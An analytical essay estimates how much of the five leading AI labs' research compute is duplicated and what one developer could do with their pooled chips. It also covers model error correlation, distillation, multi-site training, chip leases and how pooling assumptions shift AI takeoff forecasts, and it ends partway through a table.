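Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree, given their accuracy. For example, if each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions. The measure is zero for unrelated models and rises as their mistakes coincide. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

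Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they guessed at random. If a question's official answer is mistaken, accurate models will tend to give the same answer and be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, has a similar problem. It compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes are now known, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had learned anything from the other.

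The evidence from open-ended writing is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different labs often give very similar answers even when a question has many good ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which are less alike because they respond to different prompts. When they corrected for this, much of the similarity disappeared, but some remained.

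Models from rival labs are therefore less independent than one might expect, which limits their value as second opinions. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. When 20 firms chose their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably weak candidates whom any good model would reject.

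But similar mistakes do not show how much research the labs repeat. All the large labs train on much of the public internet, so two of them could use different methods and still make the same errors. They could also run the same experiments and release models with quite different strengths.

### How knowledge passes between labs

How much research a lab must repeat depends on what it can learn from others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by copying, and describes several ways knowledge spreads.

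Published papers and open-weight models are the most direct ways for one lab's findings to reach another. DeepSeek published a design that reduces the memory a model needs and a method of reinforcement learning that takes less compute, and the richest labs could use both. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. People have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but higher pay also draws people to the larger labs. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

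A lab can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges, according to Denain and Wu, and Epoch AI thinks these could have supplied 100 billion tokens of training text. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens.

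Finally, just knowing that something works helps other labs reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

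Knowledge seems to be spreading faster. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each period. Reasoning models took 8.5 months, counting from o1-preview in September 2024. In the current AI agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each period, but there have been only three periods, and they chose different benchmarks for each.

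Release dates also understate how far behind the followers are. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, and during that time its researchers could use what they had learned. Even a follower that understood a new model completely on the day of its release would need about three months for its own training run.

### What it costs to catch up

If a trailing lab could reach an old frontier with almost no compute, nearly all the compute it had spent on rediscovery before then would look redundant. Distillation provides part of that saving. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Savings are larger on narrow tests, and they shrink when the new model is much smaller than the old one. On a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, its distilled 32-billion-parameter version scored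 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%.

Comparing older models with later ones that have similar ECI scores gives another view of the savings.

| Earlier model | Training compute (FLOP) | Later model | Training compute (FLOP) | Reduction | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) | 3.3 × 10^25 | Qwen3-235B (145) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 7-fold | 5 |
| GPT-5 (150) | 6.6 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (150) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7-fold | 9 |
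| Grok 4 (147) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Kimi K2.5 (148) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 86-fold | 7 |

The Grok 4 comparison is the least informative, because Epoch AI thinks the model was inefficient for its size. The other two suggest that a follower can match a model in less than a year with about a seventh of the compute. At a steady pace, the GPT-5 comparison implies that the compute needed falls fifteenfold per year. That rate is very uncertain, since the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the pairs were chosen to compare models that used a lot of compute with successors that used little.

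Some of the sevenfold saving in compute came from improvements in training methods rather than from copying. OpenAI could also have trained a model as good as GPT-5 with less compute in 2026. The figures leave out the compute used for the followers' experiments and for any rival's model whose outputs they used.

Any savings from copying should show up in the followers' experiments, but Denain and Wu's spending comparison is inconclusive. MiniMax spent proportionally less on experiments than OpenAI, while Z.ai did not. Z.ai may have copied too, since its GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but this is only a weak hint that it learned from Claude's outputs. Despite spillovers, both companies evidently still had to run their own experiments.

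### Hedges and different methods

Google's delay in 2026 shows why several attempts can be better than one, since everyone would have had to wait if Google had been the only developer. Its chief executive had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the model had still not appeared in September, when Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index. In August, SemiAnalysis had put DeepMind's chances of returning to the front at zero, citing staff departures and poor allocation of compute. Gemini 4 Neon's score in November, four points below the leader's, suggests that this forecast was premature.

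Each additional lab adds much less of this insurance than the one before. Suppose each lab's next major model has a one-in-five chance of failing or arriving very late, independently of the others. One lab alone leaves a 20% chance that no new model arrives on time. A second lab reduces that to 4% and a third to 0.8%. Going from three labs to five reduces it only from 0.8% to about 0.03%.

Several attempts also raise the quality of the best result. If the labs' models vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 3 ECI points, the best of five will on average score about 3.5 points above that average, equal to three months of frontier progress. This assumes that the labs' results are uncorrelated. If they have a correlation of 0.75, because the labs follow similar recipes and train on similar data, the gain is half as large.

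Google's troubles were at least partly specific to Google, and rival labs are good protection against problems of that kind. They protect much less if every lab relies on the same idea and that idea stops working.

Labs have also taken different approaches. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024. Cloutier and colleagues describe how Anthropic concentrated on coding agents while OpenAI and Google competed on reasoning tests, before agents became the main area of competition. DeepSeek, with far less compute, worked on making training cheaper. The other labs later adopted each approach, so their combined research explored more approaches than any one lab's programme.

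One large organisation could, in principle, fund the same variety of teams and let them share results immediately, but it might not do so in practice. Epoch AI suggests that labs with very large training runs may prefer proven methods because a failure costs them more, and a single developer with all five labs' compute would have even larger runs.

Differences between finished models can also be useful for training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in a task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose 7.4 points from 75.1%, ending higher than that of the smaller models. They gained more when the two models in a pair had initially made different mistakes. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the benefit may be different at the frontier.

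Secrecy weakens all these arguments except the one about insurance. A lab's discovery helps its rivals only after they learn of it and reproduce it, which takes months and uses compute. Labs also rarely publish their failures, so several may try the same failed approach without knowing it.

### Rivalry and the size of the pool

Rival labs may have some of their compute only because they compete. If fear of falling behind makes each lab raise more money and buy more chips, a merged developer would have less compute than the separate labs combined.

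Nobody can observe what the labs would have invested without competitors, but the pace of releases fits the idea that competition drives them. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average gap between major releases by the leading labs fell from 213 days before reasoning models to 120 and then to 51. In eight days of July 2026, new models from several labs also made near-frontier performance two to three times cheaper, according to Artificial Analysis. But faster research methods could also have shortened the gaps, and lower prices do not show that anyone invested more.

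Competition can also reduce investment. When rivals offer nearly the same product, or an open-weight model offers most of it for far less, profits fall and investors have less reason to pay for the next training run. A company without rivals would keep more of the return on its research, though it would have less reason to hurry.

Some of the extra investment is also unproductive. Suppose a new model brings a lab $10 billion a year, with $8 billion of it coming from customers who were already paying a rival for something almost as good. The lab has reason to spend up to $10 billion on a model that adds only a little over $2 billion of value for its users. Rivalry then increases total compute, but much of the increase goes into redundant work.

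Rivalry would have to increase investment very substantially to cancel the benefit of combining the labs' chips. At the end of 2025, the five labs together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. A single developer that invested half as much as the five did would have had 1.75 times OpenAI's compute. It would have had no advantage over OpenAI if rivalry accounted for about 70% of the five labs' investment.

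### A range for the redundant share

The evidence supports a range for how much of the five labs' research is redundant, but not a precise figure. The calculation treats OpenAI as the leader, with 28% of the research compute, and assumes that final runs take 15% of each lab's research. Then

redundant share = 72% × (15% × repeated part of final runs + 85% × repeated part of other research).

In the low case, two of the four rivals' final runs are worth having, as insurance or because the models have different strengths, so half of their final-run compute is redundant. Knowledge spreads within about half a year and the labs pursue different priorities, so only a quarter of the rivals' other research repeats another lab's work.

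In the high case, all four rivals' final runs are redundant, and so is 70% of their other research. The 70% figure assumes that each rival, with full access to the other labs' results, could do that research with 30% of the compute. Savings from distillation make such a reduction conceivable, but assuming it for every rival is generous, because a lab close to the front has fewer finished answers to copy.

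| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated part of rivals' final runs | 50% | 100% |
| Repeated part of rivals' other research | 25% | 70% |
| Redundant share of the five labs' research compute | 21% | 54% |
| Redundant share of the world's operating AI compute | 4% | 10% |

The range covers only repetition between labs. It excludes developers outside the five and overlapping work within a single lab, which takeoff models also discount through the exponent λ.

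The percentages for other research are judgements rather than measurements, and they largely determine the result. Raising the repeated part of other research by ten percentage points adds six points to the redundant share of research compute, while the same change for final runs adds one point.

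## What one developer could do with the combined compute

Repeating research wastes compute only if the same chips could have done something more useful. A single developer with every chip that the five leading American labs were using at the end of 2025 would have had about 6.1 million H100e, 3.5 times OpenAI's fleet. It could have used them to train a larger model, run more experiments, or run more copies of existing models.

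### One larger training run

At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e could have performed about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, twelve times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. The combined fleet could have performed 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP, or 42 times Grok 4's compute. OpenAI could therefore have done a far larger training run than any known one without a merger, by taking chips from its users and experiments. A merged developer would face the same choice between a larger run and these other uses, and it would have five labs' users to serve.

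In its analysis of how far training could scale by 2030, Epoch AI assumes that one company could put 10% to 40% of the available power or chips into a single run. Its best guess is 26%, which assumes that the best-supplied company has a third of the total and devotes 80% of that to training. The estimate for chips is based on Google's holdings in early 2024, including chips that Google doesn't use for its frontier lab. OpenAI used only 11% of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025, so a run on 80% of its chips would use 9% of the stock. The five labs together had 38%, so a run on 80% of their combined chips would use 31%. Epoch AI's projection of a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 therefore assumes that compute is concentrated to a degree closer to that of a merged developer than to that of any real lab in 2025.

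### Joining the sites

No single data centre could have held the combined fleet. The largest at the end of 2025 was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It held about 470,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, less than 8% of the five labs' total. The largest site available to OpenAI, which it shares with Microsoft, held about 370,000. Moving a single-site run from there to New Carlisle would have increased its compute by at most 27%.

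Since August 2024, the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months. The table uses Epoch AI's latest estimates and assumes 100 days of training at 40% utilisation.

| Site | Main AI developers using it | H100e | Possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 5.0 × 10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
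| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

Each of these sites has enough chips for a run at least five times the size of Grok 4's, so a shortage of chips in one place doesn't explain why the largest known run has barely grown. But a site may not work as a single training cluster, even if all its servers are networked together.

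A run across all five sites would have 3.3 times the compute of one at Colossus 2 alone. The simplest way to organise it is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange and combine the adjustments they have calculated, and update every copy before starting the next batch. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a similar method between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

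Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger case, with 23 sites on a 4,800 km fibre network. Together the sites would have about 10 million H100e, more than the five labs had at the end of 2025. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The sites would take almost five seconds to process each batch of 1.1 billion tokens, then about 0.22 seconds to exchange adjustments to the model over links with 30 times the capacity of a transatlantic cable. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

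Existing sites would be harder to join than this calculation suggests, because it assumes identical servers everywhere, while the five labs use a mix of Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that network delays and mismatched chips hampered SpaceX's attempt to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Colossus 1 also contains several types of chip, which made it inefficient for training even on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can also significantly reduce utilisation, according to *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026). Epoch AI's scenario limits the effect of these delays by using batches so large that the sites rarely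 need to communicate.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because separate chips can work on separate attempts at a task. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which one data centre trained the model and another generated the attempts. Fetching the updated model over the slow link between them took 7.8 seconds in a 68-second training step. When one group of chips fetched the update and passed it on locally, the other groups waited only 0.45 seconds. The size of any one site matters less as labs devote more of their training compute to reinforcement learning.

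### Data and time

A merger would add much more compute than training data, because it would contribute little data beyond what the labs hold privately. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, which calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's compute would use 41 trillion tokens. A run with 3.5 times that compute would use 76 trillion, and one that used the whole combined fleet for a hundred days would use about 265 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of text, but filtering for one well-known collection removed about 85% of its text as low quality. At that rate, only 75 trillion tokens of the indexed web would remain. To make up the difference, a developer could train on the same text several times, add images and video, or generate synthetic data.

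With 3.5 times as many chips, a developer could also shorten a 100-day run to about 29 days at best. But keeping all those chips busy would normally require processing more data in each batch, and beyond a certain batch size the extra data improves each update very little.

Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. After that, the largest run could grow only by using more chips, better chips, or chips more efficiently, so a combined fleet would be more valuable.

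A merged developer would get chips that are already installed. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute lengthens the lead time for building it by about a year, so a 3.5-fold increase would add about half a year. But a much larger run also needs preparation. Berg and Ho (2025) point out in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that developers first carry out a series of smaller trial runs to find problems, and that these take time however many chips are available. They suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

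### What 3.5 times the compute buys

Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts the next token by its loss. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody could predict every word of a text. The rest, called reducible loss, falls as models grow. According to Epoch AI's summary of the Chinchilla results, it falls roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter,

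training compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters².

The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of compute, and

reducible loss ∝ compute^(−1/6).

With 3.5 times the compute, the best model has 1.9 times as many parameters and 19% less reducible loss (3.5^(−1/6) ≈ 0.81). It would also use about 1.9 times as much compute for each token it produced. Halving the reducible loss would take 64 times the training compute.

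Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a 3.5-fold increase equals about nine months of that growth. Algorithms also improve, so the increase equals less than nine months of overall progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a 3.5-fold increase equals about five and a half months of progress. At its recent pace, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises six or seven points in that time, which is roughly how far Google trailed OpenAI in June 2026. Converting compute to points this way is rough, because scores have kept rising while the largest known training run has hardly grown.

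### More experiments

Experiments avoid most of these problems. Two small training runs that test different ideas don't need to exchange data while they run, so one can use Nvidia chips in Texas while the other uses TPUs in Iowa. If one crashes, the other continues. Researchers still have to adapt their code to each type of chip, but they don't need a new fibre network.

By Tadepalli's formula, 3.5 times the research compute with the same staff would make OpenAI's software progress about 1.8 times as fast. A merger would also add the rivals' staff. But the five labs together already do all this research, so a merger would increase total progress only by replacing repeated work with new work. If between 21% and 54% of their research is redundant, the freed compute could support 27% to 117% more distinct research.

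Progress would rise by less than that, because many experiments depend on earlier results. With enough chips, a lab can finish a hundred independent one-week experiments in a week, but ten that each build on the one before still take ten weeks. Researchers also tend to test their most promising ideas first, so the extra experiments would be less valuable on average. And an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Testing it at full scale takes a large block of connected chips for weeks, so the limits on a single large run apply again.

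### More copies

Running more copies of a finished model is easier still, since each copy can answer its own users without communicating with the others. With three and a half times as many chips, a developer could run about three and a half times as many copies, wherever the chips are. In a merger, however, the developer would also take on its rivals' customers, so it would have little more capacity to serve each one, though it could offer them all the best of the five models.

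It could also use the copies for its own research, as AI workers or to produce better answers. Epoch AI's scaling analysis cites a finding that letting a model reason step by step used ten times as much compute per answer and improved the results as much as training with ten times the compute. At that ratio, a developer could match the benefit of a 3.5-fold larger training run by using 3.5 times as much compute for each answer. It would need the extra compute for every answer, though, and current models already use much of this method.

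### Leases and mergers

Chips have already started to move between rivals. In early 2026 Anthropic was short of capacity for serving users. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, compared with the tenfold the company had planned for (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster during busy hours (Alderson, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, 2026).

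In May, Anthropic eased its compute shortage by leasing Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February. The site's chips equalled a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 and about half of xAI's. Elon Musk said xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Anthropic therefore gained more research and serving capacity than xAI gave up. The site's mix of chips made it a poor place to train Grok but mattered less for running copies of Claude.

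The deals have since grown to about two and a half times their original price. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing describes two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would rent 2.1 million H100e, more than Epoch AI counts at Colossus 1 and 2 together. Either Anthropic is paying well above that price or SpaceX plans to supply chips that Epoch AI hasn't yet counted.

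SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was earning more than half its money from Anthropic and Google, while Musk was sidelining internal projects such as Grok Imagine. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that when SpaceX announced the first lease, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called it a blow to the idea that Grok would remain a frontier model. SpaceXAI is still in the field and uses part of Colossus 2, but its parent now has a strong reason to rent out chips that its own lab could use.

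Leases pool compute less securely than a merger would. Under the October terms, either company can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, and each agreement would end about three months after notice. Musk has also reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. A lab would take a risk by planning a long training run at a site it might lose at three months' notice, but it could move users to other sites more easily than it could move a training run.

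Capacity on the open market also becomes more expensive as the leading labs take more of it. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour of chip time had risen about 30% in 2026, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

### A national project

A government could pool compute on a larger scale. Berg and Ho estimate that if the United States combined private AI compute in one project and spent about the same share of its economy on it as on the Apollo programme, the project could have 27 million H100 equivalents and complete a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is around 500 times the largest run known when they wrote. Pooling existing compute accounts for only a factor of four or five of that increase, and they expect it would bring larger runs forward by about a year. The rest comes from buying more and better chips and concentrating them on one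 run.

Including China in an international project would not make the pool much larger. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies' chips would have added about a sixth to the five American labs' fleet.

### Sharing results instead of chips

If the five labs shared every research result immediately, including failures, they would no longer need to repeat one another's experiments, though each would still train its own models. On the assumptions behind the 21% to 54% range for redundant research, this would save 15% to 43% of their research compute, roughly three quarters of what a full merger would save. The labs would not need to move chips, lay new fibre or adopt a common type of chip.

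Sharing finished models could save some of the remaining duplicated compute. A lab could adapt a rival's model instead of training its own from scratch, as many developers already do with open-weight models. But labs would have less reason to pay for research whose results went to their rivals, and they might converge on the same methods.

The SpaceX leases, by contrast, give Anthropic more chips but none of xAI's findings, so the two labs can go on repeating each other's experiments, sometimes in the same building.

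## How much pooling changes a takeoff forecast

If a forecaster credited OpenAI with all the chips that the five leading labs were using at the end of 2025, the forecast would put AI milestones about ten months too early but could still get the length of takeoff right. The outcome depends on how the forecaster set the model's other inputs and on whether OpenAI's share of the chips changes. No published forecast appears to isolate this error, so the calculations below are simple arithmetic on other people's estimates and indicate only the rough size of the effect.

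### A head start of about a year

At the end of 2025, the five labs together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, and all the AI chips operating worldwide had about nine times as much. The worldwide ratio falls to seven if new chips take six months to start running, and rises to 11.5 if every chip sold was already in use. The five-lab ratio would range from 3.0 to 4.5 across Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute, with the other four labs unchanged.

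A ratio converts into time as follows:

head start in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. The estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3-fold a year.

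| Compute credited to OpenAI | Ratio | Years early at 5-fold growth | At 4-fold | At 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| World, six-month installation delay | 7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| World, central estimate | 9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| World, all chips sold | 11.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Extrapolating OpenAI's growth gives a similar estimate. Its compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, and at that pace OpenAI alone would match the five labs' 2025 total in ten months. Both estimates are consistent with the gain of about a year that Berg and Ho expect from pooling American compute, assuming the largest run stays a constant fraction of the developer's compute.

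A forecaster might instead add up the compute used in the labs' final training runs and treat the total as one run. That total has ranged from about two to ten times the compute of the largest run, so this mistake makes the forecast dates five to 20 months too early.

Even a forecast that avoids pooling can badly overestimate the largest run. AI 2027 forecast that a fictional model called Agent-1 would train from July 2025 to February 2026 on 40% of the leading company's chips, using a total of 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4, used only an eighth of that compute. The forecast apparently overestimated how much of the company's fleet would go into one run, since the fleet it predicted, about 1.6 million H100e, was close to what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At four- to fivefold annual growth, training compute takes 1.3 to 1.5 years to increase eightfold, so this error is larger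 than the one from pooling five labs. Unannounced runs may have narrowed the gap, but even the unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for an Anthropic model is only a third of the forecast.

### Dates and durations

Takeoff is the time between two levels of AI ability, so a forecasting error that moves both dates equally doesn't change its length. Davidson's best-guess takeoff runs from 10^32 to 10^36 effective FLOP. Suppose a forecast overstates the largest run 3.5-fold, or 0.54 orders of magnitude, at every date. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the forecast dates for both thresholds are 1.1 years too early, but takeoff still lasts eight years.

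The same cancellation occurs in a result from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). They study the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Combining this with a model in which compute investment also drives better algorithms, they conclude that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. Multiplying every year's compute by 3.5 doesn't change its growth rate, so it doesn't change their forecast. Their model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, so the result doesn't cover the fastest takeoff scenarios.

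The cancellation also fails when the growth rate depends on the date. Suppose an investment boom raises growth to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for the next five years, after which it drops to 0.4. If the leader begins takeoff in three years, it gets two years of fast growth and takes 8.5 years to cross four orders of magnitude. A forecast based on the five labs' combined compute has takeoff starting nine months earlier, with 2.75 years of fast growth, so crossing the same distance takes 7.9 years.

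### Discounting twice

A forecast that starts from a real training run needs no correction for rivals, because the run's compute figure doesn't include theirs. Dividing Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 3.5 to correct for rivals would give 1.4 × 10^26, about a third of what xAI had already used for Grok-3, which would imply that the frontier had moved backwards.

The error from pooling can also cancel out if the compute required for a milestone is overstated by the same factor. Davidson's requirement for full automation builds on earlier estimates of the compute needed to match the human brain. It doesn't depend on how anyone counts the labs' chips, so a pooled forecast reaches it too soon. The AI Futures Model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), takes its requirement from the trend in METR's time horizons. If its makers had overstated the compute of every past and future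 AI model 3.5-fold, their requirement would also have been 3.5 times as high, and the predicted date would have stayed the same.

Davidson and Houlden set the scaling constants in their research equation so that the simulation starts at a chosen rate of progress. If that starting rate stays the same, entering more compute changes the constants but not the simulated path of progress.

A forecaster can also double count duplication through λ, the exponent that measures how well research proceeds in parallel. Rival labs' repeated experiments already lower any value of λ estimated from the whole field, so using that value and also dividing research by 3.5 discounts the same repetition twice.

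### A lower ceiling on the largest run

One part of Davidson's model does need a correction if developers stay separate. He caps the largest run at about 10% of the world's annual compute. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used 11% of the world's operating AI chips. A run on 80% of them for four months would take 2.9% of a year's chip time:

11% × 80% × ⅓ ≈ 2.9%.

A training run that would take about 35% of OpenAI's AI computing capacity would take about 10% of the five labs' combined capacity. Davidson's ceiling therefore fits a merger of the five labs, and the ceiling for OpenAI alone should be about 3.5 times lower, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. Including non-AI chips or utilisation would lower both percentages but not change the ratio between them.

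In Davidson's simple version, which leaves out AI's contribution to research, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the largest run's share of world compute is rising, and by 0.4 once that share reaches its ceiling. At 0.4 a year, a loss of 0.54 orders of magnitude takes about 1.4 years to make up. The table assumes the share can rise tenfold after takeoff begins under the original ceiling, or 2.9-fold under the lower one.

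| Distance to cross | Takeoff with 10% ceiling | Takeoff with 2.9% ceiling | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | none |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 7.5 years | 8.9 years | 1.4 years |

A lower ceiling on the largest run's share lengthens takeoff only if the share reaches it before takeoff ends. With one order of magnitude to cross, takeoff ends before that happens. If the share reaches its ceiling before takeoff begins, the lower ceiling delays both the beginning and the end by 1.4 years, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes ten years under either ceiling.

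The correction matters more for Davidson's fastest scenarios, in which one company suddenly buys enough chips for a run a hundred times larger than any before. If takeoff takes a hundredfold increase in training compute, that jump covers all of it. A ceiling 3.5 times lower would limit the jump to about 29-fold, and the remaining 3.5-fold increase would take 1.4 years of ordinary growth. A takeoff forecast to last under a year would then last more than a year.

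AI's contribution to research would shorten these delays. Davidson's simulations suggest that it cuts the length of takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. If it cut the added time by the same factor, 1.4 years would become about seven months. The delay would also be shorter if chips were more concentrated. With the 20% share that AI 2027 forecasts for the end of 2027, a leader could devote 5.3% of a year's world compute to one run. Davidson's ceiling is 1.9 times higher, a gap that adds about eight months at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

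### Slower research

Pooling affects software progress differently, because research compute determines how fast the algorithms improve. If a lab has 1/3.5 of the pooled input and learns nothing from its rivals, its software improves at (1/3.5)^λ times the pooled rate.

In practice a lab does learn from its rivals. Let s be the fraction of their research that reaches the leader and tells it something new. Since the four rivals together have 2.5 times OpenAI's compute,

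research the leader can use = its own research × (1 + 2.5 × s).

The table gives the leader's software progress as a percentage of the pooled rate, assuming that research input is proportional to compute.

| Share of rivals' research the leader can use | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 53% | 29% |
| A quarter | 83% | 68% | 46% |
| Half | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Three quarters | 95% | 91% | 82% |

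If 25% to 70% of the rivals' research repeats other labs' work, the remaining 30% to 75% could be new to the leader. With λ at 0.5, the leader would progress at 71% to 91% of the pooled rate if those findings arrived immediately, but they arrive late. If research compute grows fourfold a year, findings that take six months to spread come from a research effort half the size of today's. This delay halves the leader's gain from its rivals and lowers its progress to 63% to 74% of the pooled rate.

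The correction also depends on whether the forecaster pools staff as well as chips. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.6 for λ and an equal split between researchers' labour and compute for experiments, so compute alone has an exponent of 0.3. A forecaster who credits OpenAI with the five labs' compute but only its own staff should reduce predicted progress to 69% of the original figure, or to 47% if the forecast also credits it with the rivals' staff.

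None of these reductions applies to a model whose constant a comes from the leader's past progress, because the fitting offsets the excess research. What matters then is how the ratio of pooled research to the research the leader can use changes after the fitting:

predicted progress ÷ actual progress = (later ratio ÷ ratio when fitted)^λ.

Above one, the pooled model is too fast; below one, it is too slow.

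### When the ratio changes

The ratio changes if the leader's share of the chips rises or if labs learn more or less from one another. The first three rows of this table assume no spillovers between labs, and the last two hold every lab's share of compute fixed.

| Change after fitting | Ratio | Predicted ÷ actual progress at λ = 0.5 | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of world AI compute rises from 5% to 20%, as AI 2027 forecasts | 20 → 5 | 0.50 | Much too slow |
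| OpenAI's share of all AI chips sold rises as it did in 2025 | 17 → 11.5 | 0.81 | Too slow |
| OpenAI's share of the five labs' compute rises as it did in 2025 | 3.8 → 3.5 | 0.96 | Slightly too slow |
| Leader can use half of rivals' research instead of a quarter | 2.2 → 1.6 | 0.85 | Too slow |
| Leader can use a tenth of rivals' research instead of half | 1.6 → 2.8 | 1.34 | Too fast |

Recent changes in the leader's share have therefore made world totals a much worse stand-in for its research than five-lab totals.

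When the leader's share of compute is rising, a pooled forecast can also predict a takeoff that starts too early and runs too slowly. AI 2027 forecasts that the world's stock of compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leader's compute 3.4-fold. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year, that takeoff begins when the leader's effective compute is 100 times its level at the end of 2024, and that it ends after another 10,000-fold increase.

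| Compute used in the forecast | Takeoff begins after | Ends after | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, treated as the leader's | 0.8 years | 5.7 years | 4.8 years |
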